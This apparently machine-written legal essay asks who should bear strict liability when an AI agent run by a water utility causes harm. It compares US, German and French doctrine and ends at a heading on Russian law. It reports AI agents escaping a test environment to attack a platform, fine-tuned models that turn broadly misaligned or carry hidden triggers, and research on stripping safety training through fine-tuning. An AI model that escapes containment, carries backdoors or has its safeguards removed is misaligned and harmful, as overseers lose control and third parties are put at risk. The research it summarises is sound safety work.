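# Who possesses a dangerous AI when developer, fine-tuner and deployer share control

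## Strict liability and the need to name a possessor

Strict liability requires people to pay for harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. It is an exception in tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. The ordinary rule is negligence, under which people pay only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Courts and legislatures keep strict liability mainly for things that remain hazardous even when handled carefully, such as explosives, wild animals and nuclear reactors. Some legal scholars want to add the most capable AI models. Explosives usually have one obvious person in charge of them, but an AI model often has several, and strict liability cannot operate until someone settles which of them has to pay.

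Car accidents show plainly how negligence law works. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a US court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. The court will not ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road, or whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. If the driver was careful, the pedestrian gets no compensation.

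The outcome is different with blasting. A contractor blasting a tunnel can measure each charge, clear the site and sound the siren, and still has to pay if a stone goes through a neighbour's roof. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives dynamite and nuclear waste as examples of things that still pose a serious risk after everyone has taken every reasonable precaution.

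Strict liability makes even careful people pay for the harm they cause, partly to influence how much of a risky activity they do. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store for the better view. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent, so under a negligence rule the driver can ignore the extra danger to pedestrians. A driver who had to pay for every injury would take the long route only if the view was worth more than the added risk. Similarly, a blasting contractor who pays for the damage from every stray stone has a reason to consider drilling instead.

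Strict liability also spares victims from proving fault, which is often hard for them. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that the injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does.

In a negligence case, proof of fault also identifies the defendant. The person to sue is whoever skipped the inspection or ignored the alarm. Under strict liability, fault no longer matters, so courts need another way to choose the defendant.

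### Five parties and one accident

The developer of an AI model trains the original version. A fine-tuner trains it further for its own purpose, and a deployer uses the result in its operations or offers it to others. The hosting provider supplies the computers the model runs on, and the user gives the instructions. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also includes chip makers and firms that supply tools for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

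Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and licenses it to a software firm, which fine-tunes it to manage industrial networks of pumps, valves and sensors. A water utility deploys the model as an agent on computers rented from a cloud company, and one of the utility's engineers tells the agent to keep the pressure steady through a dry week. The agent opens and shuts valves in a sequence that nobody foresaw, and the resulting surge wrecks the pumps of a neighbouring plant on the same main. Every firm had tested, monitored and warned as a reasonable firm would.

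The plant's owner loses in negligence and ought to win under strict liability, but still has to establish which party is liable. Causation doesn't single out one party, because the surge required the model, the fine-tuning, the deployment and the rented computers. The problem hardly comes up with blasting, because one firm holds the explosives, chooses the spot and sets them off.

The question of who possesses the AI also doesn't come up when one AI company does everything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had built the models and was running the tests itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names only two defendants, both OpenAI entities. The water utility's accident has no such obvious defendant.

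Legal systems use various words for the person who must pay under strict liability, including keeper, custodian and operator. Here, "possessor" covers them all. Legislators could recognize several possessors and make each liable for the full amount (joint and several liability), but they would still have to specify who counts as one.

### Whether AI is abnormally dangerous

All of this presupposes that strict liability applies to AI in the first place, and in the United States that is an open question. The category at issue is the abnormally dangerous activity, one that stays highly risky even with reasonable care. Many courts work from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law from the American Law Institute, an association of judges, practitioners and scholars. It does not bind courts, but they lean on it heavily. Section 520, from 1977, has six factors for a court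 to weigh:

- how high the risk is of some harm to people, land or movable property;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from common usage;
- whether the place is wrong for it;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The *Restatement (Third)*, from 2010, has a shorter test. The activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Common usage therefore rules out strict liability, so the test is in this respect harder to meet than the older one, which treats common usage only as a factor against strict liability.

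Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the six factors to a real product, a predictive tool that selects patients for extra care and that favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that the tool arguably meets the test. Her deeper argument compares AI with nuclear power, another technology whose creators admitted that it could do enormous harm and that they did not fully understand it. Congress let private companies build reactors anyway, and in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments it combined compulsory insurance with a form of no-fault liability for serious accidents. Henson would do something similar for AI. She would also drop two of the six factors, common usage and the suitability of the place, because they fit AI badly. That reform is reasonable, but by proposing it she in effect concedes that a court applying the current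 test might well decline to impose strict liability. She also argues for strict liability for only some uses of AI.

Weil's case rests mostly on the factor about reasonable care. Nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its makers intend, so a developer can follow every best practice and still release something that helps an attacker shut down a city's power grid. Sometimes the responsible choice would be to hold the model back. Weil expects that courts in negligence cases will seldom examine that choice, and will check for standard safety practices much as they check whether a driver was speeding. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds an argument about bystanders. Customers of a bad AI product can go to a competitor, while third parties like the plant in the example have no such leverage. (For catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, Weil proposes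 punitive damages after near misses.)

Developers' own statements are some evidence of how large the risk is. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, collects many of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. By the plaintiffs' account, Anthropic also told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Such statements concern the worst outcomes from frontier models, the most capable ones, so they are little help in judging the risk from a water utility's valve controller.

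Courts have been slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities. But van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, partly because so few firms do it.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks courts should mostly stay with negligence. One of his doctrinal reasons is that as more developers learn to build models with dangerous capabilities, it will get harder to call the activity uncommon. But a lot depends on how one describes the activity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas running an AI agent is fast becoming ordinary business. A court will therefore find an unusual activity, carried out by a developer, if it looks at training, but may find nothing unusual if it looks at deployment.

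Courts have also generally imposed this kind of strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's highest court required that the danger lie in the activity itself and not in someone's improper use of a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the same pattern for manufacturers whose products have left their control. On that pattern, the developer resembles the dynamite factory and the water utility resembles the blaster, which roughly suggests that the utility possesses the model.

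Ramakrishnan's main argument concerns benefits that developers do not capture. As an invented example, suppose that a release carries $6 million of expected harm even after all reasonable care. It earns the developer $4 million and gives other people $10 million in benefits that the developer is not paid for, so society gains $8 million. A strictly liable developer would lose $2 million and so would not release the model, while a careful developer under a negligence rule would. If the uncaptured benefits were only $1 million, the release would cost society $1 million, and strict liability would rightly stop it. A negligence rule would stop it only if a court were prepared to call the release itself unreasonable.

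The argument depends on how large the benefits that developers don't capture are, and Ramakrishnan expects them to be large for general-purpose models, as they were for computers and the internet. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make developers pay for all the harm and have the government subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy for AI development does not affect particular decisions about what a model will do. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however generous its grants.

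This seems right for models that give information to millions of people. It is less convincing for the agent at the water utility, because the utility and its customers get most of the benefit and can pay for it, while the plant next door gets only the risk.

Ramakrishnan objects to limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, arguing that no clear line separates these from the rest. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code. A negligence court can weigh these differences of degree directly.

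Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree most sharply about which harms negligence covers. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that it does not cover harm from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no one can identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model may itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for an AI developer that had defended itself by pleading that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead plead that they took reasonable precautions.

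The drug cases show that Weil's claim is too strong. But Ramakrishnan's reply relies on social norms. Courts don't impose strict liability on ordinary driving because society accepts its risks, and society has not accepted the release of dangerous models. If utilities everywhere start running AI agents, people may accept those risks too, and the utility's decision to deploy will start to look like the truck driver's choice of route.

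Ramakrishnan would make fault easier to prove by borrowing from *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that treats certain accidents as evidence of carelessness in themselves. When a model clearly malfunctions, say by urging a teenager to commit suicide, the victim could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was careful. Either version would help a victim who faces a single company, but cases against several companies are harder because the doctrine traditionally required that the defendant alone controlled the thing that did the damage. A jury might infer from the wrecked pumps that somebody was careless, but not whether it was the developer, the fine-tuner or the utility.

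One of Ramakrishnan's examples involves shared control. A developer gives a university a copy of its newest model, the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks no court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to doubt the university. He notes that courts have refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for someone else's defective final product. His argument is persuasive about the developer, but it leaves open whether the university should be strictly liable. It therefore counts more against treating the developer as the possessor than against strict liability itself.

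*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) takes a middle position, proposing negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the harm. Sorting by use looks more promising than a single rule for all of AI, because the argument from benefits leads to very different conclusions for a medical chatbot and a valve controller.

### Stolen data and financial loss

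Strict liability traditionally covers physical harm such as wrecked pumps. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. It later covered explosives and wild animals, which also injure people and damage property. Both Restatements focus on physical harm. Henson accepts this limit and would apply strict liability to AI only for injury to persons, land or personal property.

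Suppose the agent leaves the pumps alone and instead copies the plant's customer files or empties its bank account. No machine has broken and nobody is hurt, so the owner would first have to persuade a court that data or an account balance counts as the right kind of property, or that the doctrine should be extended to cover the loss. Even in the original accident, a customer of the plant who missed a delivery has suffered only a financial loss and will usually recover nothing.

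Negligence law does not solve this, because it too imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless, but under current doctrine the developer owes the consumer no duty of care. He wants courts to create one for cases where the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

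The gap matters a good deal for AI agents because they do most of their work on computers. In a suit under unfair competition and public nuisance law, the California Attorney General alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, in addition to the attack on Hugging Face. The suit seeks penalties and an injunction. It also alleges fault, including a flawed test environment and missed warnings, so it is unlikely to show how a court would treat a careful company whose agent did the same.

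### When a statute supplies the premise

A legislature can bypass the argument over the Restatements by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would do this for the development, training and release of frontier models by frontier developers. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, and the model could not be a defendant. The institute's reason, given in its summary of the proposal, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb.

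The bill is only a proposal. A single clause would both impose strict liability and name the developer as the possessor. A court that imposed strict liability without such a statute would still have to decide which of the five parties was the possessor. If neither a court nor a legislature applies strict liability to the water utility's agent, the question of who possessed it does not arise, and the plant's owner must prove that someone was careless.

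## What each party can control in an AI model

Five parties were involved in the water utility's accident, and most of them could have made the surge less likely. How much each could have done depends on how the utility accessed the model. A firm that sends requests to a model over the internet controls much less of it than a firm with a copy on its own machines.

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. The developer then adds safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. After that, the fine-tuner trains the model on more data, which for a pump controller might be years of commands from experienced operators. Each stage changes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input.

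The deployer can also control the model without changing its weights. System instructions, which the model receives before each task, might tell it never to close two main valves within a minute, but a model can fail to follow them. Limits on its tools and permissions are more reliable, because if the valve software rejects a command to close the second valve within that minute, the agent cannot close it, however it was trained. Once the agent is running, someone can also monitor it, replace its model with a newer version, or shut it down.

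### Four ways of supplying a model

The table shows who usually holds each control under four common arrangements. Contracts can change who holds some of these controls, and a hosting provider can stop any model that runs on its computers.

| Control | Used through the developer's interface | Fine-tuned on the developer's servers | Licensed to run on the customer's machines | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
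| Pretraining | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Safety training | Developer | Developer, though the customer's data can weaken it | Developer | Developer until release, then anyone with a copy |
| Fine-tuning | Developer | Customer picks the data, developer runs the training | Whoever the licence allows | Anyone with a copy |
| System instructions | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Deployer | Deployer |
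| Tools and permissions | Deployer, and developer for tools it hosts | Deployer, and developer for tools it hosts | Deployer | Deployer |
| Monitoring | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Updating | Developer | Developer for the original model, customer for its own fine-tuning | Developer makes new versions, customer installs them | Anyone, for their own copy |
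| Shutting down | Developer for everyone, deployer for itself | Developer for everyone, deployer for itself | Customer | Anyone, for their own copy |

A developer has the most control when customers use its model through its own interface. Every request passes through computers that the developer runs or rents, so it can block a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But the developer may know very little about the utility's pipes. It can see a command to close valve 14 without knowing that a neighbouring plant shares the main. The utility knows about the shared main and decides whether the agent may operate the valve.

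Fine-tuning on the developer's servers splits control over training. The customer picks the examples, while the developer runs the job and can inspect the data. The customer also depends on the developer's timetable. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and the last day for new training jobs is January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the model they were built on. A customer who discovers dangerous behavior in its model in February 2027 will be able to rewrite the model's instructions or stop using it, but not retrain it there. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers and decides when their fine-tuned versions stop running. It keeps them running after OpenAI retires the original model, according to *Announcing extended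 support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

The best evidence about licensed models comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In March 2026 the Department excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain, after the company refused to permit every lawful use of them. The Department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and could not access, alter or shut down a model in service. The Department and outside cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing either ban.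 The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

Anthropic did keep one important kind of influence. It cannot update a Claude model the way a software firm patches a program, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a different statute from the one in the California case, which Anthropic had won. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had set aside the worry about a kill switch and pointed to a remaining one: "The model is unpredictable."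 (The remark appears in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).)

The majority also took "manipulate" in the statute to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deliberate subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a trade association that supported Anthropic, criticises the majority's reading. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

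Both courts were applying procurement law, so neither ruling settles who would pay for an accident, but the facts show how control was divided. Anthropic had great influence over how each version tended to behave but none over a copy in service. A utility that licensed a model on these terms would be in the Department's position. Only the utility could stop the valves halfway through, much as only the driver of a leased truck can brake.

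The developer of an open-weight model cannot count on its original version staying in use. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, note that people redistribute and adapt these models without oversight, so the developer cannot enforce protective measures during or after fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers assess a range of possible modified versions before release. After release, developers can publish warnings and better versions, but they can't recall copies already distributed.

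### How fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

A fine-tuner can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and Hossain and colleagues cite several later studies in which harmless training data had the same effect. So a software firm that trains a model on harmless pump logs may make it more likely to help an intruder damage the pumps.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change its behavior in unrelated areas, an effect the team first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended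 questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used the ordinary GPT-4o to grade the answers for harmfulness. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. One suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or when they used the same flawed code but had the user ask for the flaws, say for a class on security. They hypothesize that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers. Giving someone flawed code without telling them looks malicious unless they asked for it.

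They also compared these models with others fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but showed no such broad misbehaviour. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests while giving terrible answers to innocent ones. A fine-tuner who only checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests could easily miss the problem.

Other researchers have found the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 40.7 percent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran, using a correction they had derived from the model before fine-tuning.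 This lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent, so whoever runs a damaged model may be able to partly repair it without retraining.

The fine-tuner supplies the bad data in all these experiments, but the original model seems to contribute too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before any fine-tuning and is linked to the kind of character the model is imitating. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to 0.0. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused misalignment, which rose to 45.4 percent as the researchers added more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to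 particular questions would be afterwards.

On this evidence, the developer's model contains a weakness and the fine-tuner's data triggers it. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, so safety training is not the only cause. In principle a developer could look for the weakness before licensing a model. A fine-tuner could suppress it during training, but only with access to the model's internals, which customers who fine-tune on the developer's servers generally lack.

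These results don't mean that every fine-tuner is reckless. Most of the training sets were at least partly artificial, and the researchers made them bad on purpose. Betley and colleagues describe one follow-up in which at least 75 percent of the coding examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. They also accept that their test questions may not predict harm in practice. A software firm with clean pump logs probably has more to fear from the ordinary weakening of safeguards than from emergent misalignment. Logs from operators who habitually cut corners would be closer to the experiments' training data, though nobody seems to have tried anything like that with an industrial controller.

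### Whether safeguards survive modification

Developers would keep more control if their safety training survived later fine-tuning, but so far it doesn't survive a determined effort to remove it. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with special protection, to nine kinds of modification, and searched for the most damaging settings for each pairing. They scored the modified models from 0 to 1 on how fully they complied with harmful requests, counting only modifications that left general abilities largely intact. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74. The models were fairly small, and the scores measure what a capable attacker can achieve, so they are weak evidence of how often routine fine-tuning weakens safety training.

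Published claims about protective methods have tended to be too optimistic. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. The best methods withstood several hundred steps when other teams tested them.

Some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, hoping that a model can't be made to reveal what it never learned. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that it took few resources to reproduce a filtered model's apparent tamper resistance in an unfiltered one. This suggests that the filtering itself may add little or no resistance.

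*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tests of modified versions. It identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only such model whose developer reported trying hostile fine-tuning before release.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream removes the guardrails from a model accessed through the developer's interface, the developer's liability should shrink and the deployer's or user's should grow. This is reasonable when the developer has screened the customer's data and tested the fine-tuned model, and the customer has evaded both checks. The argument is less convincing for open-weight models, because a developer that releases one today should expect somebody to remove the safeguards and can no longer check for it. If the developer kept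 the model on its own servers, it could mix safety examples into the customer's data or repair the model after fine-tuning.

### Tracing an accident to one party

After the surge wrecks the pumps, the plant's owner may have a log of valve commands, but a command to close a valve looks the same whether the cause lay in pretraining, fine-tuning or a badly written instruction. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) addresses the research problem of tracing a model's behaviour to the stages of training that shaped it. Philosophers and computer scientists have formally defined causal responsibility, but mainly for small problems with separate decisions. Training a large model involves a very long series of tiny adjustments, each depending on the ones before.

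Testing only the finished model is of limited help, because a bad result could reflect a fault that existed before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses this by comparing each model before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour. It also includes a second model, fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, and checks whether fine-tuning has simply made the model less capable. This last check would be important for the pump controller, because an incompetent agent can cause a surge without being misaligned.

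The test also has to resemble the conditions of the accident. Betley and colleagues made models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the request. They also found more misbehaviour when a question's format resembled that of the training data. Investigators who only chatted with the valve agent would have learned very little about how it handles valves.

Suppose the investigators do much better and rebuild the dry week in a simulator. They run it 1,000 times with each of four versions of the system and get these (invented) results:

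- with the fine-tuned model, as the utility deployed it, 60 surges;
- with the developer's original model in its place, 2 surges;
- with a rival developer's model after the same fine-tuning, 3 surges;
- with the fine-tuned model and a limit on how fast it may close valves, no surges.

The developer will point out that its model was nearly harmless until the software firm fine-tuned it. The software firm will reply that its data did almost no damage to the rival's model. Both will add that the utility could have prevented every surge with a simple limit. All three claims are correct, since a different original model would have avoided 57 of the 60 surges, leaving out the fine-tuning would have avoided 58, and the limit would have avoided all 60. These numbers add up to 175, but there were only 60 surges, so they can't serve as shares of the damage. The experiment shows that each firm's choice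 mattered, but it does not establish how to divide liability. A legal threshold at which a fine-tuner becomes a model's provider would not settle this, since a firm can cross it without having caused the surge.

Even an inconclusive experiment like this one needs good records, and different firms hold them. The most useful would be:

- exact copies of the original and fine-tuned models, since either may have been retired by the time of the lawsuit;
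- the fine-tuning data, with test results from before and after;
- the system instructions and permissions in force during the dry week;
- a log of what the agent read, which commands it sent and how the valves responded;
- any alerts from monitoring, and a list of who could see them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of records that runs from the source data through the decision to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Such a chain would show what happened at the utility, but showing why would also require the two models and their test results. It also matters who can read the records. Claude Gov's monitoring recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. A court that found a string of high scores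 in such a case could not fairly conclude that the developer had ignored them.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes using such records to score each party's responsibility for each harm from 0 to 1. Without the records, the method can still identify who was involved, but it can't base the scores on what caused the harm. Somebody would still have to choose a rule for cases where the parties' contributions overlap, as in the simulated surges, even if the records were available.

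The plant's owner is least able to do any of this, because the owner has none of the records. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from the US law on cleaning up polluted sites and requiring any company that claims a smaller share of the harm to prove it. Companies would then have a reason to keep good records, since gaps would count against them. If the law named one possessor in advance, the owner would have to prove even less, only that the agent caused the surge, and the firms could argue about the training data among themselves.

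## The tests that pick the possessor

Legal systems with strict liability already have tests for deciding who pays. Courts and legislatures developed them for things such as boilers, lorries, gas cylinders and swarms of bees. Under most of these tests, the possessor is whoever had power over the dangerous thing, regardless of what made it go wrong. That would help the owner of the wrecked pumps, who cannot trace the cause of the surge. One French doctrine depends on the cause, and it comes closest to dividing possession of an AI model between its developer and its deployer.

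### The German keeper

Germany has no general rule of strict liability for dangerous things. As Wagner explains in *Strict Liability* (2012), its legislature has passed separate statutes for trains, cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and other hazards, and its courts refuse to extend them by analogy. The Road Traffic Act makes the keeper (Halter) of a car pay for the harm it causes but does not define "keeper". The courts have defined a keeper as someone who uses the vehicle for their own account and has the power over it that such use requires.

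People use a car for their own account if they pay to run it and benefit from its trips. They have the necessary power if they decide when, where and why it is driven. Ownership is good evidence of both but not decisive. In 1983 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a leasing company was not the keeper of a car it had leased out long-term, because the customer paid the running costs and decided how the car was used.

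Wagner justifies this kind of liability on the ground that the defendant created or controlled a source of danger. Büyüksagis and van Boom, in *Strict Liability in Contemporary European Codification*, add that the same person benefits financially from it. The keeper test checks whether one person meets both criteria, so whoever decides that a trip is worth making also pays for any harm it causes.

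The water utility is the obvious keeper of the valve agent. It pays for the agent, saves the cost of having engineers watch the pressure all night, and decides whether the agent may operate the valves. A usage-based licence fee alone would not make the developer a keeper, just as no court would call a filling station the keeper of a car because it earns more the further the car goes. The answer could change if the software firm sold steady pressure as a service, ran the agent itself and chose its settings. It would then have much of the power and some of the profit, and German law allows a car to have more than one keeper.

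All this assumes a statute that covers AI, because German courts would not create the liability themselves. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the strict liability for gas and electricity installations to a water supply, and parliament had to pass an act to extend the rule to pipes that carry liquids. Under that act, the plant's owner might win without mentioning AI, by suing the utility as the holder of the pipes.

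### French custody

In France, the thing doesn't have to be dangerous. Article 1242 of the Civil Code, which was Article 1384 until 2016, makes people liable for harm caused by things in their custody (garde). For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read that phrase only as an introduction to the rules on animals and buildings that follow it. Some scholars then proposed making owners liable for harm caused by their things, regardless of fault. According to a UNJF law course, the Teffaine case of 1896, about a boiler explosion that killed a mechanic, strengthened their position.

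The Jand'heur case of 1930 concerned a lorry that had hit a girl. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that custodians cannot escape liability by proving that they were careful, but must show that the harm came from an outside cause. Büyüksagis and van Boom note that French courts have since applied the rule to things as harmless as grills and mailboxes.

The usual definition of custody, from a 1941 case about a stolen car, is the use, direction and control of the thing. Use means employing it for one's own purposes, direction means deciding what it does, and control means being able to supervise it and prevent harm. The owner is presumed to be the custodian. Employees who handle a thing for their employer normally are not custodians, so the engineer who told the agent to keep the pressure steady does not have custody of it, but the utility does, at least if it had enough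 control.

A French court could also hold the utility liable without deciding whether a model is a "thing". The valves and the water in the main are things, and the utility has custody of both. This route could become important because the Ministry of Justice's 2017 draft reform would limit the rule to physical things.

### Structure and behaviour

The same person usually has the use, direction and control of a thing, but these can be split between people when the thing is a sealed container. In 1946 the legal scholar Berthold Goldman proposed two kinds of custody for such cases. Whoever handles and uses the thing has custody of its behaviour (garde du comportement), while whoever is responsible for its internal make-up, typically the manufacturer, has custody of its structure (garde de la structure).

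The Cour de cassation took up the idea in January 1956, in a case about compressed oxygen cylinders that the gas company L'Oxygène liquide had sent out through a carrier. One exploded during delivery and injured people nearby. The lower court had treated custody as passing with the cylinders, and the Cour de cassation quashed its judgment. In its view, owners who hand a thing to someone else remain liable unless the recipient also gains every means of preventing the harm it may do. Given the special nature of these containers, the lower court should have asked whether the holder could supervise and control everything in them. A carrier can avoid dropping a cylinder, but can't look inside for a weak wall or contaminated gas. In 1960, after a rehearing, the Cour de cassation let a judgment against the gas company stand.

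French courts later applied the idea to fizzy-drink bottles that burst and television sets that imploded. According to a course text from the Université d'Orléans, it applies to products that have a dynamism of their own.

An AI agent has plenty of that, and the utility is in much the same position as the carrier. The utility chose the job, wrote the instructions and could have limited how fast the valves close, but it could not have found a dangerous tendency among billions of parameters. On this analogy, the utility has custody of the agent's behaviour and pays if the surge came from the way it used the agent. The developer has custody of the structure and pays if the surge came from the model itself. This split matches each party's abilities more closely than a rule that always names the same party.

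This test works less well when a model has been fine-tuned. A single company was responsible for the contents of the oxygen cylinder, whereas the developer and the software firm that fine-tuned the model both shaped its parameters. The software firm changed them last, which makes it the more natural custodian of the structure. But the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that bad training data can trigger a weakness already in the original model, and the developer had the first chance to look for it.

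The victim also has to find out what went wrong. In the invented simulation of the dry week, a different choice by any one of the three firms prevented nearly every surge, but even that result would not show whether the fault lay in structure or behaviour. A court could presume that it lay in the structure unless the developer proved otherwise, but then the presumption would largely determine who the possessor is.

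The analogy is even weaker for open-weight models. The 1956 ruling depended on the holder being unable to control what was inside the cylinder. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change every parameter in it, though hardly anyone can tell what a given parameter does. Because carriers don't open full oxygen cylinders, French courts have not had to decide whether access without understanding is enough to transfer custody of the structure.

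The courts have also narrowed the doctrine. In 2003 the Cour de cassation refused to apply it to a cigarette maker after a smoker died of lung cancer, broadly because the harm came from the act of smoking. EU product liability law, which France adopted in 1998, has narrowed it much further. The court held in 2010, and again in 2018, that victims cannot use the custody rule against a producer where the product liability rules apply, because such a claim amounts to a complaint that the product was unsafe. They must prove a defect instead. Custody of the structure was mostly a way to reach manufacturers, so little of it is left, and the 2017 draft reform does not mention it. A legislature could still copy the idea for AI, but a French court is unlikely to apply it to a developer today.

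### The Russian possessor by title

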